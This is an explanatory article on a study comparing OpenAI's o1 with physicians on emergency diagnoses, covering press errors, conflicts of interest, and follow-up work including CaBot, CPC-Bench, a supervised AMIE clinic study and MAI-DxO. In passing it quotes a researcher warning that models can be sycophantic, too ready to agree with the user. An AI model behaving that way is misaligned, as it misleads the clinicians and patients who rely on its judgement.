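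Some of these experts have a stake in the subject. Faisal leads Nightingale AI, a project to build an open health model from British and European data, and he used his comments to argue for it over closed American models. Harrison disclosed that he and the paper's senior authors are editors at the journal *NEJM AI*. Alderman is leading a project to write a public guide to health chatbots. These interests don't invalidate their comments, and the favorable and critical experts mostly agree about the facts. They all regard the diagnostic result as real, and none of them claims it shows a benefit to patients.

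### The headlines and the press release

The original headline of NPR's story (Stone, 2026), *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, was wrong because none of the doctors compared with the model were emergency physicians. NPR changed "ER doctors" to "doctors" and published a correction on 1 May, the day after the paper came out. The corrected story still had a photo caption saying that researchers had tested the model against ER doctors.

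TechCrunch also changed its headline after Panthagani's criticism. The new headline is *In Harvard study, AI offered more accurate emergency room diagnoses than two human doctors*. It is among the most accurate because it gives the number of doctors and refers only to diagnostic accuracy.

Other reports got the numbers right but left something out or misidentified the model. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compares o1's 67% with 55% "for physicians", which is the better doctor's score. Leaving out the other doctor's 50% makes the gap look smaller, but it also hides that there were only two doctors. Angelo correctly describes them as internists, but both Angelo and The Medical Republic say o1-preview diagnosed the emergency patients, when it was actually o1.

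Harvard Magazine made a more serious mistake when it reported that o1-preview could "conduct real world triage" and that the researchers had assessed it "in a live clinical setting". o1 read the records after the visits were over, and it listed possible diagnoses instead of deciding how urgently anyone needed care.

The press release contributed to the confusion with its phrase "emergency room decisions". Carneiro objected to the phrase but thought the release was careful about clinical safety. The paper's discussion also contributed. Brodeur and colleagues write there that the three touchpoints "mirror the high-stakes decisions" of emergency departments, and only later, among the limitations, that these decisions are often not about diagnostic accuracy. A reporter who read only the first passage could easily have written the wrong headline in good faith.

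Manrai and Rodman were more careful in interviews. Manrai told Harvard Magazine that the findings don't mean AI replaces doctors, "despite what some companies" are likely to say, and warned that models make mistakes and can be sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). Rodman said he did not want "AI doctor companies" to cut doctors out or minimize supervision, and that the results did not support doing so. In June he told Narang that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance is not just an artifact of artificial cases, but that simply deploying a model does not necessarily improve care. His claim is narrower than most of the headlines, and the emergency results support it.

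### Who had something to gain?

The funders listed in *Science* were the US National Institutes of Health, Harvard Medical School, Stanford programs, and the Macy and Moore foundations, and did not include OpenAI.

Some of the authors have ties to companies other than OpenAI. Horvitz works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and the team ran o1 on Microsoft's cloud service. The declaration lists his employer but not the investment. Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. That gives him no obvious reason to favor o1, though it might give him one to favor medical AI in general.

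Kanjee receives royalties from Oakstone Publishing and from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, one of the conventional resources that doctors used in the trials. Any influence this had on him would more likely have been against the AI. Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns both the teaching cases and the journal that publishes the conferences, and has consulted for the health care company Lumeris. Chen co-founded Reaction Explorer, works as a paid medical expert witness, and has accepted fees or travel expenses for talks to companies including the drug developer Insitro and the insurer General Reinsurance. Olson's spouse works for Exact Sciences, which makes cancer tests.

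None of these interests indicates a particular flaw in the results. The authors' professional stake is probably more relevant, because several of them have built much of their recent work on testing LLMs, and two of them set the emergency diagnoses and scored the lists. Blinding limited how much their hopes could affect those scores. It didn't protect the scores on the written cases, where the graders were also authors and saw only answers from o1-preview.

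## What did the group test next, and has the work reached live patients?

o1-preview was 19 months old when *Science* published the results on 30 April 2026, and the paper itself acknowledges that newer models had supplanted it. By then the group had built a larger benchmark and an AI system that argues for its diagnoses like an expert. It had also tried AI with live patients, but the system came from Google, not OpenAI. At a Beth Israel clinic, 100 people described their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a clinician. The group has not published a trial of whether AI improves patients' health.

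The model's age doesn't change the finding that o1 diagnosed more of the emergency patients than two internists did. Part of the delay came from publishing, since the emergency results became public in May 2025, when o1 was about five months old. But the scores are now a poor guide for a hospital choosing software. Current models would probably score higher, and they may make different mistakes that only a new test would reveal. "We've largely moved on with our research," Rodman told Narang in June 2026.

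### An AI that presents cases

The o1-preview tests on published conferences scored the model's list of diagnoses and its choice of next test, but not the argument for them. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, tried to reproduce the expert discussant's whole performance. Their system, Dr. CaBot, shares its name with Richard Cabot, the doctor who introduced the conferences.

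CaBot first finds two earlier conferences that resemble the new case. It gives their discussion sections to a reasoning model, usually OpenAI's o3, as examples of style. The model then searches 1.6 million abstracts from clinical journals, up to 25 times, and writes a discussion with citations. CaBot can also turn the discussion into narrated slides, which the researchers told it to deliver with "uh" and "um".

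Five internal medicine physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original discussant, and tried to identify which was which. They were right about 16 of the 62 texts (26%), whereas guessing would have got about half right. Because the texts came in pairs, 16 of 62 amounts to about eight pairs out of 31, and guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not tell the two apart, but the physicians probably did notice a difference and mistook the AI's text for the human one. They also rated CaBot higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engaging the learner, so they may have assumed that a person wrote the better text.

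The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed one of CaBot's diagnoses in a 2025 conference by Dhaliwal and colleagues. It was the first AI diagnosis in the series.

A later version of the CaBot paper added a harder test. The researchers gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. The patients had been referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health. Genetic counselors compared CaBot's answers with the network's conclusions.

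| Patients | Number | Correct broad category | Specific disease or gene named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) |
| The network evaluated the patient and found a diagnosis | 26 | 16 (62%) | 13 (50%) |
| The network only suggested a diagnosis from the records | 46 | 34 (74%) | 33 (72%) |
| The referral letter did not mention the diagnosis | 26 | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |

The abstract reports the 69%, but the last row is the most informative. It apparently means that the other 46 letters mentioned the diagnosis, perhaps as one possibility among several. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 38 of those 46 patients, compared with 8 of the 26 whose letters did not mention it. Picking the right suggestion out of a long letter is useful, but easier than thinking of a disease nobody had considered. Still, eight correct answers from letters alone is impressive, because these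 patients had already had extensive testing.

### A benchmark that a computer can grade

The same paper introduced CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions in ten tasks, drawn from 7,102 conferences going back to 1923 and from the journal's image quizzes. Two physicians could not read every answer at that scale, so another LLM, GPT-4.1, grades the open-ended diagnoses and testing plans. When it graded whether a list contained the right diagnosis, its grades matched those of physicians for 86% of 1,467 lists. That is accurate enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but grading errors could explain a gap of two or three points.

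CaBot answered 81% of the text questions correctly, compared with 76% for o3 without the extra tools. Much of that lead probably comes from one task, finding the article that supports a medical claim. CaBot found the right article for 54% of 659 claims and o3 for 27%, as expected given that only CaBot could search a database. The five-point lead therefore doesn't show that CaBot is much better at diagnosis.

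Two other tasks bear on questions that the o1 experiments left open. In one, a model receives a case in stages and gives a new list of diagnoses after each stage. After the first stage, the reasoning model o3 had the right disease on its list in 27% of 377 cases, and GPT-4o had it in 24%. By the fifth, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o had gained 15, so o3's small lead grew as the models received more information.

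The other task tests how much a model depends on a doctor's earlier work. A normal finding, such as no swollen lymph nodes, appears in a case report because a doctor thought to check for it. When the researchers removed these findings, the share of cases in which the models ranked the correct diagnosis first fell by about two to three percentage points, less than critics of edited cases might have expected. But the researchers left in the abnormal findings, and a doctor had to look for many of those too.

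CPC-Bench also tests models on images, which the o1 study left out. CaBot identified 79% of skin images and 76% of tissue samples correctly, but only 58% to 67% of radiology images and 58% of heart-related ones. Its tools hardly helped, since it scored 68% across all tasks with images and o3 scored 67%. Manrai told Harvard Magazine in April 2026 that the group was running parallel studies on images and other signals, and that the results were improving rapidly.

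A score of 58% is hard to judge without knowing how doctors would do. Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that benchmarks for medical AI need human performance as a baseline. GPT-4 scored low on the Grey Matters cases, for instance, but doctors without AI scored lower still. CPC-Bench does not yet fully meet this standard, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that several of its tasks have no large set of human results for comparison.

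### A hundred patients at a Beth Israel clinic

The group's first prospective study of an AI that talks to patients used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system that interviews people by text chat. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients as their care happens instead of reading their records afterward. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) had compared AMIE with primary care doctors in 149 scenarios played by actors, and AMIE was more accurate. However, the doctors also had to use text chat, which is not how they normally work.

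*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at Beth Israel's primary care practice from April to November 2025. Rodman, a senior author, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

The patients had all booked an urgent care visit. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE from home about their symptoms, and at the end AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due to see each patient received the transcript and a summary. A doctor from the hospital watched every chat through screen sharing and had instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

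Nobody had to stop a chat, but the supervising doctors spoke up in three cases: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

A hundred chats without a stop is reassuring, but rare dangers could still have escaped notice. If a fraction p of all chats needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be

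(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is 3%. The data are therefore compatible with a problem in up to about three chats in every 100. The patients were also unlikely to be in immediate danger, because clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The study excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. No patient turned out to need the emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognized one who did.

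Two patients missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the charts and decided on each patient's diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). The match was among the first three for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%).

These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and it often rested on the judgement of the clinician at the visit, who had usually been sent AMIE's suggestions beforehand. If a suggestion influenced the diagnosis in the chart, AMIE was credited with matching an answer it had helped to produce. Consistent with such an influence, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test, but the difference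 was not significant. Another possible explanation is that minor illnesses that clear up without tests are easier to diagnose.

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those in the clinicians' notes. Three internists rated each case without being told the source. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the safety (p = 1.0) or appropriateness (p = 0.1) of the plans. The clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective, which fits Brodeur's warning about unnecessary tests.

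The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. However, the clinicians' notes may not have listed every disease they considered. The blinding was also weaker than in the emergency study. The raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

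The clinicians completed surveys for 60 visits, but in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, they found AMIE helpful 75% of the time, and 57% of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it can't show whether that influence was good. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half thought the system would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy.

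The team also changed models during the study. After 50 chats, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the headline results combine the two. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues expected little loss of quality. A larger trial would take longer and could easily outlast the model it was testing, so the 19-month gap in the *Science* paper seems less exceptional.

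### Software that looks for mistakes

Rodman told Narang that the most obvious use for models like o1 is "trying to identify errors before they happen". The software would run in the background, read each patient's record as it grew, and alert someone if the doctors seemed to be heading in the wrong direction. He called this an "E trigger", short for electronic trigger. Hospitals can already search records for simple warning signs, such as a patient who returns soon after going home. An LLM could also read the notes and detect symptoms that don't fit the diagnosis.

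This would avoid one difficulty of the GPT-4 trials, where doctors had to decide when to consult the chatbot and what to ask it. This also resembles what o1 did in the emergency experiment.

False alarms could be a serious problem, because busy doctors soon learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and doctors misdiagnose 100 of them. The software raises an alarm whenever the doctors' diagnosis is missing from its own list of five. At admission, o1's list lacked the right diagnosis for 14 of 76 patients, or 18%. At that rate, the software would raise about 165 alarms among the 900 patients whose doctors were right. Even if it caught 80 of the 100 mistakes, two out of three alarms would be false. The true proportion might be lower, because patients whom doctors diagnose correctly are probably easier for the model too.

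Raising an alarm only when the model is confident may not solve this problem. In the AMIE study, AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose as each conversation went on, but higher confidence did not go with greater accuracy. The researchers point out that studies of doctors have found the same. The group has not yet published a test of error-detecting software in a working hospital.

### MIRA and Microsoft's diagnostic system

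Two systems from other teams had to decide what information to collect, which o1 did not do with the emergency records. MIRA, developed by a team led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden, worked on 574 emergency cases in a simulated record system, where it questioned an AI playing the patient, ordered tests and planned treatment. On 311 cases that doctors also attempted, it made the right diagnosis in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four specialists and 71.1% for a team of specialists and residents, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who discuss a case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 of the journal's conferences, rewritten so that the system had to ask for each finding and the researchers could add up the cost of its tests. In the version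 that *Science* published in October 2026, it solved 83% of these cases, while doctors solved 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, it scored 80% and doctors 47%. MIRA adds treatment decisions to the Beth Israel design, but its cases come from the same hospital. They were taken from MIMIC-IV, a database of Beth Israel patients, according to *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026). Both studies used simulated encounters, and neither tested specialists working as a team on the hardest cases.

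Microsoft's MAI-DxO may soon be tested with live patients at Beth Israel. Horvitz, a co-author of the o1 paper, is also an author of the 2025 preprint on the system. Researchers plan to test how well it triages people in the emergency department's waiting room, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. This would address two weaknesses of the AMIE study, in which clinicians could read the AI's suggestions first and nobody needed emergency care. Microsoft announced the study in October 2026 but gave no start date.
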